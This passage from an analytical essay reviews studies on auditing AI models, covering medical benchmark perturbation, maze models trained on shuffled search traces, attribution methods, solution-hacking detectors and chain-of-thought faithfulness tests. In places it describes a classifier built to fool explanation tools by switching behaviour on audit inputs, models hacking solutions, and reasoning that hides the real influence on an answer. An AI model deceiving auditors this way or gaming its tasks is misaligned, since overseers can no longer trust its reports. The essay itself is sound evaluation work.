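Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasoned would keep its accuracy on the new questions, because the medicine hasn't changed. I think this is too strong. The model could answer an original question by choosing the best of five options. The new version required it to decide that none of the four remaining treatments or diagnoses was good enough, which is a harder judgement. Doctors might also do worse on the new versions, but Bedi and colleagues did not test any. They also did not grade the models' written reasoning, so their results don't show whether the wrong answers were the ones with flawed reasoning.

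In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5 on 175 medical questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the accompanying picture. Each question had five options, so guessing would give 20 per cent. GPT-5 got 66.3 per cent right with the pictures and 37.7 per cent without them. When Gu and colleagues also replaced the four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, its accuracy without the pictures fell to 20 per cent. This suggests that GPT-5 had been using familiar combinations of questions and options, perhaps because it had seen some of the questions in training.

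However, a model that can guess without the picture may still use the picture when it has one. With the pictures present, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 66.3 to 90.9 per cent when the wrong options were replaced, and to 70.9 per cent when the options were reordered. Without the pictures, reordering the options lowered its accuracy. If GPT-5 had depended mainly on familiar options, both changes should have lowered its accuracy with or without the pictures.

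A more direct test replaced each picture with one that made a different option correct. On 40 questions, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3 to 51.7 per cent, which Gu and colleagues take as a sign that it had learned to associate particular pictures with particular answers. But a model that ignored the pictures would have repeated its original answers, so it could have been right about the new versions only where it had been wrong about the old ones, at most 16.7 per cent of the time. GPT-5 must therefore have based its answer on the new picture in many cases. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the new pictures may also have been harder to read.

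They also read the models' explanations and found right answers supported by invented details, including descriptions of images the models had not received. They do not report how often this happened, or whether the models were more likely to fail on the altered versions of those questions.

Newer models still vary in how well they handle such changes. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compared GPT-5 with DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max. In 5 of 40 cases, GPT-5 alone abandoned a correct judgement when the researchers introduced a contradiction. All four models were equally good at recognising which cases were urgent.

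### Models trained on irrelevant reasoning

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) built models whose written reasoning was always nonsense. Under new conditions, these models mostly did as well as models trained on correct reasoning, or better. They should have done badly if flawed written reasoning predicts failure under such conditions.

In one study, researchers trained small language models from scratch to find a path through a maze on a 30-by-30 grid. The written reasoning was a record of A*, a standard search method. A* keeps a list of cells to explore and repeatedly picks the one with the lowest sum of the distance travelled to reach it and the estimated distance left to the goal. It then adds that cell's neighbours to the list. Because each step follows fixed rules, a program can check whether a model's written search is valid, which nobody can do reliably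 for reasoning in ordinary English.

Valmeekam and colleagues compared two groups of models trained on the same 500,000 mazes and correct paths. One group also learned from the correct search record for each maze, while the other learned from shuffled records, so that each maze came with the record for a different one. Both groups were tested on 1,000 mazes of each of five kinds. The Wilson, Kruskal and depth-first mazes have no loops, while the drunkard's walk and Searchformer mazes can have loops and look more like caves. The table gives the percentage of each kind solved.

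| Test mazes | Trained on Wilson mazes, correct records | Trained on Wilson mazes, shuffled records | Trained on Searchformer mazes, correct records | Trained on Searchformer mazes, shuffled records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 79.9 | 83.3 | 40.8 | 45.8 |
| Kruskal | 83.2 | 85.0 | 44.6 | 51.0 |
| Depth-first | 54.0 | 52.6 | 19.9 | 29.0 |
| Drunkard's walk | 0.0 | 11.7 | 62.1 | 95.4 |
| Searchformer | 0.0 | 0.2 | 56.2 | 89.1 |

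The models trained on shuffled records never wrote a valid search for a maze they solved, so an auditor who read their reasoning would have rejected them and approved those trained on correct records. Yet in seven of the eight comparisons on an unfamiliar kind of maze, the model trained on shuffled records solved more. Approving the model trained on correct records of Wilson mazes would also have been a mistake. Its written search was valid for 97.7 per cent of the Wilson mazes it solved, but it solved no drunkard's walk mazes.

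The records did help, since a model trained on Wilson mazes without them solved only 10 per cent of the mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues suspect that the extra text helps the model produce the answer without describing how it does so. Further training that rewarded right answers also weakened the link between valid reasoning and right answers. The model trained on correct Searchformer records improved from 56.2 to 89.1 per cent of Searchformer mazes solved, while the share of its solutions with a valid search fell from 81.1 to 43.4 per cent.

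Some of Valmeekam and colleagues' results are more favourable to auditors. On mazes that needed a longer search than any in training, accuracy fell as low as 16.2 per cent, and only about half of the solutions had a valid search, compared with 88 per cent on mazes of familiar length. Invalid reasoning therefore became more common as the model began to fail. They also argue that valid reasoning doesn't reliably predict right answers, because some right answers came with invalid searches. But that also depends on how often wrong answers come with valid searches. If 97.7 per cent of right answers have a valid search but hardly any wrong ones do, an invalid search is a strong sign that the answer is wrong.

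The experiment is strong evidence against audits that rely on what a model writes, but weaker evidence against the claim that bad reasoning leads to failure. The models with shuffled records must have found their paths by some procedure that the text did not describe, and it may have been a good one. An audit that tested the procedure directly, for instance by adding a wall across the chosen path and checking whether the model went around it, might have approved those models.

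The result also may not fully apply to the models people use. Valmeekam and colleagues got largely consistent results when they trained an existing 8-billion-parameter model the same way, but no developer deliberately trains a commercial model on shuffled reasoning. They claim only that a model can do well even if its written reasoning is meaningless. In Leng and colleagues' medical calculations, however, a wrong answer was more likely when the text skipped a rule. The link between flawed reasoning and wrong answers probably depends on the task and the model's training, so an auditor would need to establish it for each model before relying on it.

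### From the test to real use

Ren et al., Leng et al. and Wang et al. each compared reasoning with answers within a single test. Their results can help people decide which answers to double-check and how to interpret a score, but they don't show what will happen when conditions change. Bedi et al. and Gu et al. changed the conditions but didn't report whether flawed reasoning had predicted which answers would fail. Only Valmeekam et al. both varied the quality of the written reasoning and tested the models under new conditions, and for their maze models, the prediction that worse reasoning would mean more wrong answers was mostly wrong. None of the six groups tracked a model after it was put into use.

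A better study would test whether flawed reasoning behind a right answer predicts wrong answers to similar questions. Auditors would grade the reasoning behind every answer without knowing which answers were right, and the researchers would then set the wrong answers aside. For each remaining question, they would write several new versions that need the same knowledge but change the wording, the options or the irrelevant details. If the model failed 30 per cent of the new versions where its original reasoning was flawed and 20 per cent where it was sound, about 300 questions in each group would be enough to detect the difference four times out of five.

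The researchers would also have to control for question difficulty, since models reason badly about hard questions and would fail more of the new versions anyway. They could compare models that all got the same question right, some with sound reasoning and some with flawed reasoning. If the models with flawed reasoning still did worse on the new versions, the audit would have provided information that the score could not. If they did no worse, a developer could learn as much by using a harder test.

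This would show whether individual answers are fragile, but a hospital or a bank has to accept or reject a whole model. To inform that decision, researchers would need to audit a group of models with similar test scores before release, then record how accurate each one is in use. The number of models matters more than the number of questions. Reliably detecting even a fairly strong correlation of 0.5 between flawed reasoning and later loss of accuracy would take about 30 models, and several versions of the same model would not count as independent cases. The models would also have to do work where someone eventually learns the right answer, such as coding insurance claims or reading scans of patients who later have a biopsy.

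## How often audits flag sound models and pass flawed ones

Such a study would tell us little if the auditors often misjudged the reasoning they graded. A hospital or bank that rejects a model because of an audit also needs to know how often the audit catches flawed models and how often it flags sound ones. Researchers have measured these rates for only a few kinds of audit, often using models with faults they had planted.

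### How one attribution method works

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a widely used attribution method that explains one prediction at a time and needs no access to the model's internals. To explain why a classifier labelled a photograph "wolf", LIME divides the picture into patches and makes many copies with random patches greyed out. It records the probability of "wolf" that the classifier gives each copy, then fits a simple formula that estimates this probability by adding up a weight for every visible patch. Copies closer to the original count for more in the fit. The patches with the largest weights are the explanation.

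Suppose a picture has only two patches, the animal and the snow. The classifier gives "wolf" a probability of 0.9 for the whole picture, 0.8 when only the snow is visible, 0.2 when only the animal is visible, and 0.1 when both are greyed out. A formula that starts at 0.1 and adds 0.7 for the snow and 0.1 for the animal fits all four results, so LIME would highlight the snow.

Real photographs have many more patches, and few classifiers simply add up the patches' effects, so the formula is usually an approximation. A half-grey photograph also looks unlike anything in the training data, so the classifier may respond to it oddly. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues exploited this difference between real and altered inputs in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). They built a classifier that decided real cases by race but switched to a harmless feature when it detected an altered input, and LIME's explanations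 pointed to the harmless feature. Few developers would go to such trouble, but an auditor who doesn't trust the developer can't rely on LIME alone.

### What people conclude from explanations

To test LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which the wolves had snow behind them and the huskies did not. They first showed 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning ten of its predictions without explanations. Eight were right, and the other two misclassified a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. At this stage, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing LIME's explanations, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

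The share who withheld their trust therefore rose from 63 to 89 per cent. This estimates only sensitivity. The experiment included no sound classifier, so it can't show how many students would have rejected one after seeing an odd-looking explanation. The two wrong predictions were also a strong hint, since nearly half the students had thought of snow without any help.

In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues asked people to choose between two classifiers that sorted messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. One had learned from raw messages, including irrelevant words in their headers, and scored 94.0 per cent on the ordinary test. The other had learned from cleaned messages and scored 88.6 per cent. But on new web pages, the first scored 57.3 per cent and the second 69.0 per cent. The participants, recruited online, were not experts in machine learning, but 89 per cent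 of them picked the better classifier after seeing a well-chosen set of LIME explanations. This is good evidence that an audit can correct a misleading ranking based on test scores. However, the participants only had to compare two models, which is easier than deciding whether a single model is good enough to use.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked 54 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for sale. Some of the classifiers were sound, while others had faults, such as recognising breeds by the background. The participants saw attribution maps alongside the predictions, but they failed to identify the faulty classifiers from the maps and relied mainly on whether the predictions were right. In separate tests without human judges, the maps did reveal the reliance on backgrounds, so the participants had useful evidence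 that they didn't act on.

In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations help people detect a model's reliance on a spurious cue when they do not know which cue to look for. They planted a tag, a stripe or a blurred background in pictures of dogs and in X-rays of hands and knees, and trained models that demonstrably relied on these cues. The explanations were ineffective at detecting unknown cues, especially the blur. Some attribution methods also indicated reliance on a cue in models that did not use it, so an auditor using them could reject a sound model as well as pass a flawed one.

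The famous successes of attribution may therefore be unrepresentative. The copyright tag on the horse photographs and the snow behind the wolves were visible objects that an auditor could recognise as irrelevant. If two hospitals' X-ray machines produce slightly different textures across the whole film, an attribution map has no single place to highlight.

### Information that a model carries but does not use

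Some audits look inside a model for information it shouldn't need, as Cajas and colleagues did with sex, age and race in chest X-ray models. Finding such information doesn't prove that it affects the diagnosis. A typical network reduces an X-ray to a list of numbers and calculates the diagnosis from a weighted sum of them. Bones change with age, so the numbers that describe bones will also indicate the patient's approximate age. But the final sum may give those numbers little weight, or weights whose effects cancel out.

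Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, trained networks to detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, in X-rays. They then tried to predict each patient's age from the networks' internal numbers. These predictions were off by 11.9 years on average, compared with 13.6 years for always guessing the average age and 6.4 years for a network trained to estimate age. So the effusion networks carried some information about age, although they weren't trained to estimate it.

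To find out whether the networks used information about age, Brown and colleagues trained 125 versions, rewarding or penalising each to a different degree for carrying it. If using age makes a network less accurate for some age groups, the accuracy gap between groups should shrink as the network carries less information about age. They repeated this with a biased training set, in which patients with effusion were about 11 years older than the others, and with a balanced set, in which the two groups were of similar age.

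They then compared networks from the two sets whose internal numbers predicted age about equally well, with errors between 8.5 and 9.5 years. Performance differed by an average of 1.6 per cent per decade of age for the networks trained on balanced data and by 47 per cent for those trained on biased data. An auditor who measured only the error in predicting age could not have told the two groups apart.

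An auditor might well have wrongly concluded that a model for recognising skin conditions was using youth as a shortcut for identifying acne. The patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, the model carried a good deal of information about age, and it often missed acne in older patients. But when Brown and colleagues varied how much information about age the model carried, the performance gap between age groups did not change systematically.

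The acne test failed to detect a shortcut but didn't rule one out. The rank correlation between the age-prediction error and the gap was −0.18 for acne, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). It was only slightly stronger for effusion, using the original data (−0.22, p = 0.02), and Brown and colleagues counted that as a shortcut. The acne model did perform poorly on older patients, and a clinic could refuse it for that reason without knowing the cause.

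The method also requires training the model many times, so an outside auditor could rarely use it. It tests a training procedure rather than the particular network a hospital buys, and D'Amour and colleagues found that networks from the same procedure can behave differently.

Natural language autoencoders, a new tool from Anthropic, have a similar weakness. They translate a language model's internal state into an English description, and are trained to produce descriptions from which a second network can reconstruct the state. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a description can identify a state without explaining what it does, much as a room number identifies a patient but not her illness. For instance, the description might be that the model believes it is being tested. Experiments support the claim that some internal state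 differs between tests and ordinary use, but that state might only reflect that the prompt looks artificial.

Šekrst and Geld consider intervention a better check. In one earlier experiment, researchers asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When they replaced its internal representation of Texas with one for California, its answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This is strong evidence that the model used the representation, but getting such evidence takes a lot of work for each prompt.

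### The error rates of a solution-hacking detector

Ren and colleagues' study of solution hacking, in which a model gets the right answer by an illegitimate shortcut, is unusual in reporting both error rates. They compared the verdicts of their panel of three language models with blind judgements by experts who held doctorates in the relevant subject. The panel wrongly flagged 32 of the 190 solutions the experts considered clean (17 per cent) and missed 40 of the 103 they considered hacked (39 per cent). It agreed with the experts on 75 per cent of the solutions, but a detector that never flagged anything would have agreed on 65 per cent.

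Ren and colleagues describe all their figures for hacking as lower bounds because misses outnumbered false alarms. But the balance between the two errors depends on how common hacking is. If a share *p* of solutions is hacked, false alarms make up 0.168(1 − *p*) of all solutions and misses make up 0.388*p*. The two are equal when *p* is 0.168/(0.168 + 0.388), or about 30 per cent. Below that level, the panel flags more solutions than are hacked. The table applies the same error rates to 1,000 solutions.

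| Solutions actually hacked | Hacks flagged | Clean solutions flagged | All flags | Flags that are right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61 | 152 | 213 | 29 |
| 200 | 122 | 135 | 257 | 48 |
| 300 | 183 | 118 | 301 | 61 |
| 400 | 245 | 101 | 346 | 71 |

If a model hacked 10 per cent of its solutions, the panel would flag 21 per cent, and most of those flags would be false. In the experts' sample, 35 per cent of the solutions were hacked, partly because Ren and colleagues deliberately included many that an earlier version of the detector had flagged. So the lower bound may not hold for every model.

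However, the error rates can't be the same for all models and problems. At these rates, the panel would flag 17 per cent of solutions even if no model ever hacked. But it flagged only 14.1 per cent of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's solutions, 12.3 per cent of those by another model, Kimi-K3, and 2.2 per cent of solutions to easy textbook problems. Its false-alarm rate on the textbook problems was therefore at most slightly above 2 per cent. It flagged 60.4 per cent of GPT-4.1's solutions, which would mean that about 98 per cent of them were hacked if the measured rates applied.

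The choice of sample probably explains part of the discrepancy. Clean solutions that looked suspicious to the earlier detector are likely to look suspicious to the panel too, so the 17 per cent is probably too high for ordinary solutions. The sample also had too few of the subtle hacks that the earlier detector overlooked, so the panel probably misses more than 39 per cent of ordinary hacks.

Ren and colleagues also made a calculation that avoids this problem, although it concerns the earlier detector, a single language model. In physics, that detector flagged about 13 per cent of the solutions by the three models that the experts examined. The experts confirmed 54 per cent of its flags and found hacks in 17 per cent of the solutions it passed. The true share of hacks would then be 0.54 × 13 plus 0.17 × 87, or about 22 per cent. Similar corrections raised the estimate from 31 to about 37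 per cent in mathematics and from 21 to about 38 per cent in chemistry.

This is good evidence that the earlier detector undercounted hacking by those three models. It does not show that the panel undercounts hacking by Kimi-K3, whose solutions the experts did not label. It also gives little reason to trust any single flag, since nearly half of the physics flags were wrong even though the total was too low. A developer that has had experts label a sample of its own model's solutions could reasonably use such a detector to estimate how common hacking is, but not to declare a particular solution invalid.

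The result also depends on the auditor. Given the same 300 solutions, GPT-5.2 flagged 46.4 per cent as hacked, while Gemini and Claude each flagged about 26 per cent. Ren and colleagues also used a checker that looked for mistakes in individual steps. Among solutions with right answers, it flagged 53 per cent of the honest ones and passed 15 per cent of the hacked ones. Such a checker can flag a sound solution for a harmless slip, and it can pass a numerical search that contains no mistakes but skips the derivation the problem asks for.

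### Removing the clues that a model cites

Removal tests don't depend on a judge's opinion in this way, but they can still mislead. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) gave 150 medical exam questions to six language models and asked each model to name the clinical concepts behind its answer. They then deleted one concept at a time from the question, asked again, and counted the concept as necessary if the answer changed. Only 23.3 per cent of the cited concepts passed this test.

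Right answers did worse on average, with 21 per cent of their cited concepts necessary, compared with 40 per cent for wrong answers. Bolla and colleagues suggest that models often get the right answer by a shortcut and then make up a plausible medical justification. But a model that reasons well from plenty of evidence would produce the same pattern.

Suppose a patient has crushing chest pain, an abnormal heart tracing and a raised level of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. A careful model diagnoses a heart attack if at least two of these three signs are present. Deleting any one sign leaves the other two, so the diagnosis never changes and the model scores 0 out of 3. A careless model uses only the heart tracing but cites all three signs. Its diagnosis changes only when the tracing is deleted, so it scores 1 out of 3, which the test ranks above the careful model's score.

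Deleting the signs in combinations would correct this. The careful model changes its answer whenever any two signs are missing, while the careless one keeps its answer as long as the tracing is there. LIME, which hides many patches at once, would also give the careful model's three signs equal weight if every combination counted equally. Bolla and colleagues acknowledge that redundant clues can remain after a deletion and recommend removing several concepts together in future work.

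Their results on difficulty fit this explanation. On questions that most models got right, only 3.5 per cent of the concepts cited by one model, MiniMax-M2.5, were necessary, compared with 38.2 per cent on the hardest questions. The scores can't show whether models rely more on shortcuts when questions are easy, as Bolla and colleagues think, or whether the questions are easy because several clues point to the same answer, so that no single clue is necessary.

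Random variation also makes the removal test hard to interpret. When the researchers asked each unchanged question ten times, the share of runs that gave the same answer ranged from 0.73 for OpenBioLLM to 0.96 for MedGemma. If the removal test had the same randomness, OpenBioLLM would have changed its answer perhaps a quarter of the time with nothing deleted, only slightly less than its actual score of 0.28. Bolla and colleagues report no control in which they repeated the unchanged question alongside the altered ones, so we can't tell how much of the score reflects the deletions. Random variation could also help explain the higher scores for wrong answers, since uncertain answers are more likely both to be wrong and to change between runs.

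A worked example from Bolla and colleagues illustrates why a control is needed. GPT-4o-mini cites DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic condition, as one reason for its answer about a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect. The syndrome does not appear in the question as they summarise it, so there was apparently nothing to delete. Yet they record that the answer changed and count the syndrome as a genuine cause.

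A hospital that rejected models with low scores on the removal test would choose poorly. MiniMax-M2.5 had the lowest score, 0.13, but answered 83 per cent of the questions correctly. OpenBioLLM scored more than twice as high but got only 55 per cent right. The study is a good reason not to accept a model's list of reasons at face value, but it doesn't show that three quarters of those reasons played no part in the answers.

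### Coherent arguments for wrong conclusions

Auditors of written reasoning often don't have the right answer, because in real use nobody knows it yet. *RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026) studied this situation with a language model as the auditor. The auditor checked only whether each model's steps supported its conclusion, then gave the model a chance to revise.

The audit worked well when the reasoning and the answer disagreed. In one arithmetic problem, Llama 3.3 correctly added 20 and 25 to get 45 but then answered 50 because the user had suggested it. The auditor pointed out the contradiction, and the model corrected its answer. Across 500 such problems, wrong suggestions from the user lowered Llama's accuracy from 96.2 to 90.2 per cent, and the audit raised it to 96.6.

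But every version of the audit failed with every model on 51 questions about cause and effect. The models identified the variables and argued coherently for biased conclusions. For example, someone might infer that a treatment works because the patients who chose it recovered more often. The steps can be consistent even though healthier patients were more likely to choose the treatment. Checking consistency won't expose that mistake unless the auditor knows enough about the subject to question the premises. The pneumonia researchers similarly needed doctors to explain the asthma rule.

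The audit's criticism also led GPT-4o to abandon 22.3 per cent of its right answers to the causal questions, and its overall accuracy did not improve. The verdict on a model could also depend on which model judged it. With GPT-4o as the judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet seemed to respond sensibly to criticism, abandoning 17.1 per cent of its right answers and correcting more answers than it made wrong. When Chang and Geng had the stronger GPT-5.2 judge the same responses, the share of right answers abandoned rose to 33.3 per cent, and the model made more answers wrong than it corrected. These are all older models, but a developer that audits a new model with a weaker one may be falsely reassured in the same way.

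### Whether an unmentioned hint proves unfaithfulness

All of these checks on written reasoning are less useful if the text doesn't match what produced the answer. To test faithfulness, researchers usually plant a hint in the question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A." If the model switches to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, they call its reasoning unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) reports results for three small language models. By this standard, at least 80 per cent of their reasoning was unfaithful in every setting tested.

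Zaman and Srivastava argue that this confuses an unfaithful explanation with an incomplete one, since no short text can list everything that influenced an answer. They applied two other tests to the reasoning that had failed. One replaced the written reasoning with three dots, which changed the answer in more than 20 per cent of cases in many settings and in up to 60 per cent for one model. The other made the model unlearn individual steps of its reasoning, which changed that same model's answer in at least half of the cases where the test could be applied. So the written reasoning often affected the answer even when it left out the hint.

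Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many responses to each question, keeping those in which the model followed the hint. With 16 such responses, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor was close to 90 per cent for Google's Gemma model, but below 50 per cent for the other two. They take the increase with more responses as evidence that the stated reasoning is incomplete. But if each response had only a 13 per cent chance of mentioning the professor, the chance that at least one of 16 would is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89 per cent. At that rate, a user who reads one response would usually not learn about the hint. When the hint was hidden in the question's formatting or metadata, sampling more responses made little difference.

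The two sides are partly answering different questions. An unmentioned hint doesn't prove that the rest of the explanation is false, so it doesn't alone justify rejecting a model as deceptive. But it shows that an explanation can omit the deciding influence, so an auditor can't clear a model of using a shortcut just because its reasoning never mentions one.

Other measures of faithfulness can contradict the hint test. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3 per cent. They also measured how far the probabilities of the possible answers shifted when they prevented the model from using its written reasoning. A larger shift should mean that the model depends more on what it wrote, but DeepSeek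 scored higher on this measure. Jia and colleagues conclude that the probability measure is unreliable. Their conclusion depends on mentioning the hint being the right standard, which Zaman and Srivastava dispute.

Some evidence of unfaithfulness doesn't depend on planted hints. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models 4,834 pairs of reversed questions. For example, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and then whether the salt flat is south of the river. It usually said no to both. For the first question it reasoned correctly about the hemispheres, but for the second it claimed the comparison was meaningless for places on different continents.

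Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if the model was much more accurate on one version than on the other and its mistakes matched a general bias towards "yes" or "no" on that kind of question. The share of unfaithful pairs ranged from 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 13.49 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. These rates are far below the 80 per cent from the hint test partly because they cover all pairs, while the hint test covers only cases in which the model followed a hint.

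Arcuschin and colleagues also checked for flags that arose by chance. For the eight models with the lowest rates, they collected many more responses to each question, and on average 24 per cent of the flagged pairs no longer met the criteria. They acknowledge that the remaining flags may not show a hidden bias either, because the wording of a question may affect which facts the model recalls, and the model may then reason honestly from those facts. They think a hidden bias is more likely, partly because they could detect signs of it inside a model before the reasoning began.

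Developers' own reports in 2026 warn that written reasoning is becoming less dependable as evidence of how a model reached its answer.

### Settling on an answer too early

Another way to check written reasoning is to find when the model reaches its answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes a test that cuts the reasoning off after each sentence and prompts the model for an answer. If the later sentences never change the answer, they may only justify a conclusion the model had already reached.

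In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) developed this idea into a detector of shortcuts. After each reasoning step, the detector forces the model to start its answer and measures how strongly its predictions favour a few possible next words. If they strongly favour a few words from the beginning, the detector flags the reasoning as suspicious. The researchers tested this on three small models and planted the shortcuts themselves. In some cases they included the answer in the prompt, and in others they trained the model on questions that contained a hidden clue or rewarded it for certain wrong answers.

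The detector's AUC was between 0.78 and 0.95 in mathematics and between 0.64 and 0.77 on questions about computer code (guessing scores 0.5). It did better in every setting than GPT-4o, which looked for shortcuts in the written reasoning. This is promising for audits that don't rely on the text. But Zhang and colleagues chose the cut-off for flagging a response using examples where they already knew which responses relied on a shortcut. An auditor looking for an unknown shortcut would have no such examples.

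A model can also settle on an answer early because it can answer correctly without written reasoning. Asked whether 91 is prime, a good model may factor it at once as 7 × 13 and then write out the division as an explanation. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* acknowledges that reasoning written after the conclusion can still be faithful. According to *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), when models already strongly favour an answer, they mostly give it with or without written reasoning.

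The detector might therefore raise more false alarms on easy questions, where a good model is often confident from the start. The mathematics tests don't measure this, because Zhang and colleagues kept only challenging problems. An auditor could estimate the false-alarm rate by running the detector on questions of similar difficulty with no known shortcut. The auditor could then check each flag by removing the suspected hint and asking the question again.

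## When rejection costs less than release

A flag from a fallible audit makes it more probable that a model is flawed, but the decision-maker still has to know how probable a flaw must be to justify rejecting the model. Doctors have the same problem when they aren't sure whether a patient is ill. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. A doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat at once above the upper one, and otherwise test and act on the result.

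*Clinical decision theory* (Habbema, 1995) illustrates the method with a patient who may have a blood clot in a deep vein. If there is a clot, drugs that prevent clotting cut the risk of death from 10 to 2 per cent, a benefit of 8 percentage points. If there is no clot, the drugs carry a 1 per cent risk of fatal bleeding. The possible benefit is eight times the possible harm, so treatment is better once the probability of a clot exceeds about 11 per cent, or odds of one to eight. A doctor can therefore be right to treat a patient who probably doesn't have a clot.

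Rejecting a model is like giving the drug, since it helps if the suspected fault is there and does harm if it isn't. Let *R* be the loss from rejecting a sound model and *A* the loss from deploying a shortcut-driven one, both measured against the fallback. If *p* is the probability that the model is shortcut-driven, rejection avoids a loss of *A* with probability *p* and causes a loss of *R* with probability 1 − *p*. Rejection is better when *pA* is greater than (1 − *p*)*R*, which is the same as

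*p* > *R* / (*R* + *A*)

If deploying a shortcut-driven model is as bad as rejecting a sound one, rejection has the lower expected loss when the probability that the model is shortcut-driven exceeds 50 per cent. If deploying a shortcut-driven model is three times as bad, the threshold falls to 25 per cent.

### A worked example

Suppose a hospital is considering a model that scored 92 per cent on its test (all numbers here are invented). If the model is sound, it will be right 92 per cent of the time at this hospital. If it is shortcut-driven, the cue it relies on will be unreliable there, and it will be right 70 per cent of the time. The hospital's existing system, the fallback, is right 86 per cent of the time. Rejecting a sound model therefore loses 6 points of accuracy (*R*), and accepting a shortcut-driven one loses 16 (*A*). Rejection is better if the probability that the model is shortcut-driven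 is above the threshold of 6/22, or 27 per cent.

The hospital thinks that 20 per cent of models like this one are shortcut-driven. That is below the threshold, so without an audit it should deploy the model, with an expected accuracy of 87.6 per cent. Suppose it can order an audit with a sensitivity of 61 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 17 per cent. Ren and colleagues' panel had these rates, but on single solutions rather than whole models. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 such models.

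| | Flagged | Passed | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 136 | 664 | 800 |
| Shortcut-driven | 122 | 78 | 200 |
| Total | 258 | 742 | 1,000 |
| Share that are shortcut-driven (%) | 47 | 11 | 20 |

A flag raises the probability that a model is unsound to 47 per cent, so the hospital should reject it. A pass lowers that probability to 11 per cent, so the hospital should deploy the model. More than half of the rejected models are sound, but the policy still raises expected accuracy to 88.7 per cent, because the hospital loses 6 points on each of the 136 sound models it rejects and saves 16 points on each of the 122 unsound ones. An audit that made no mistakes would raise expected accuracy to 90.8 per cent, so this one achieves about a third of the possible gain.

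The example assumes that the cue is certain to break. If the cue instead keeps working with probability *h*, *A* falls to 16 − 22*h*, and the threshold becomes 27 per cent divided by (1 − *h*). When *h* is one half, the threshold is 55 per cent, and the flag no longer justifies rejection. When *h* is above 73 per cent, the hospital should deploy the model even if it is certain that the model relies on the shortcut, because it can still expect the model to do better than the fallback.

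### When an audit can change the decision

The hospital will seldom have good evidence for its starting probability of 20 per cent, but a rough estimate is often enough. With the 86 per cent fallback, a flag justifies rejection if the starting probability is above about 9 per cent, and a pass justifies deployment if that probability is below about 44 per cent. Between these limits the hospital should follow the audit. Outside them the audit can't change the decision, so the hospital should either find a better test or decide without one.

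The quality of the fallback matters just as much. If the existing system is right only 80 per cent of the time, *R* rises to 12 points, *A* falls to 10, and the threshold becomes 55 per cent. A flagged model is still only 47 per cent likely to be shortcut-driven, so this hospital should deploy it. Its expected accuracy is 81.6 per cent, which is poor but better than the existing system. Two hospitals with different fallbacks can therefore be right to act differently on the same audit of the same model.

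Tests also have drawbacks. In Habbema's example, the doctor could settle the diagnosis with venography, an X-ray examination of the veins, but the procedure kills 0.2 per cent of patients. It is worth the risk only if the probability of a clot is between 2.5 and 80 per cent. The main drawback of a reasoning audit is likely to be delay. If the hospital expects to use the model for two years and keeps the 86 per cent fallback during the audit, deploying the model without an audit would be better only if the audit took more than about ten months.

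### Adding a removal test

If the audit identifies a suspected cue, a hospital can follow up a flag with a removal test. Suppose the test has 80 per cent sensitivity and a 10 per cent false-alarm rate, and that its errors are independent of the audit's. If a flagged model also fails the test, the probability that it is shortcut-driven rises from 47 to 88 per cent, and even the hospital with the 80 per cent fallback should reject it. If the model passes, the probability falls to 17 per cent, and both hospitals should deploy it.

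With the 86 per cent fallback, following up every flag with the removal test raises expected accuracy from 88.7 to 89.1 per cent. The number of sound models rejected falls from 136 to about 14 in every thousand, but the number of shortcut-driven models deployed rises from 78 to 102, because the test wrongly clears some that the audit had caught.

If the hospital could run the removal test on all 1,000 models, expected accuracy would reach 89.7 per cent, and the original audit would be redundant because the removal test would settle every case. But the hospital can only remove cues it already suspects, so the audit's main use in this arrangement is to find cues worth testing.

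The 88 per cent figure depends heavily on the two tests being independent. Two language models that judge the same written reasoning may both wrongly flag an unusual but valid method. If the second test wrongly flagged 40 per cent of the sound models that the audit had already wrongly flagged, instead of 10 per cent, the probability that a model with two flags is unsound would be only 64 per cent. An auditor who wants an independent second opinion should therefore choose a test that works differently from the audit.

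### Harms that accuracy does not count

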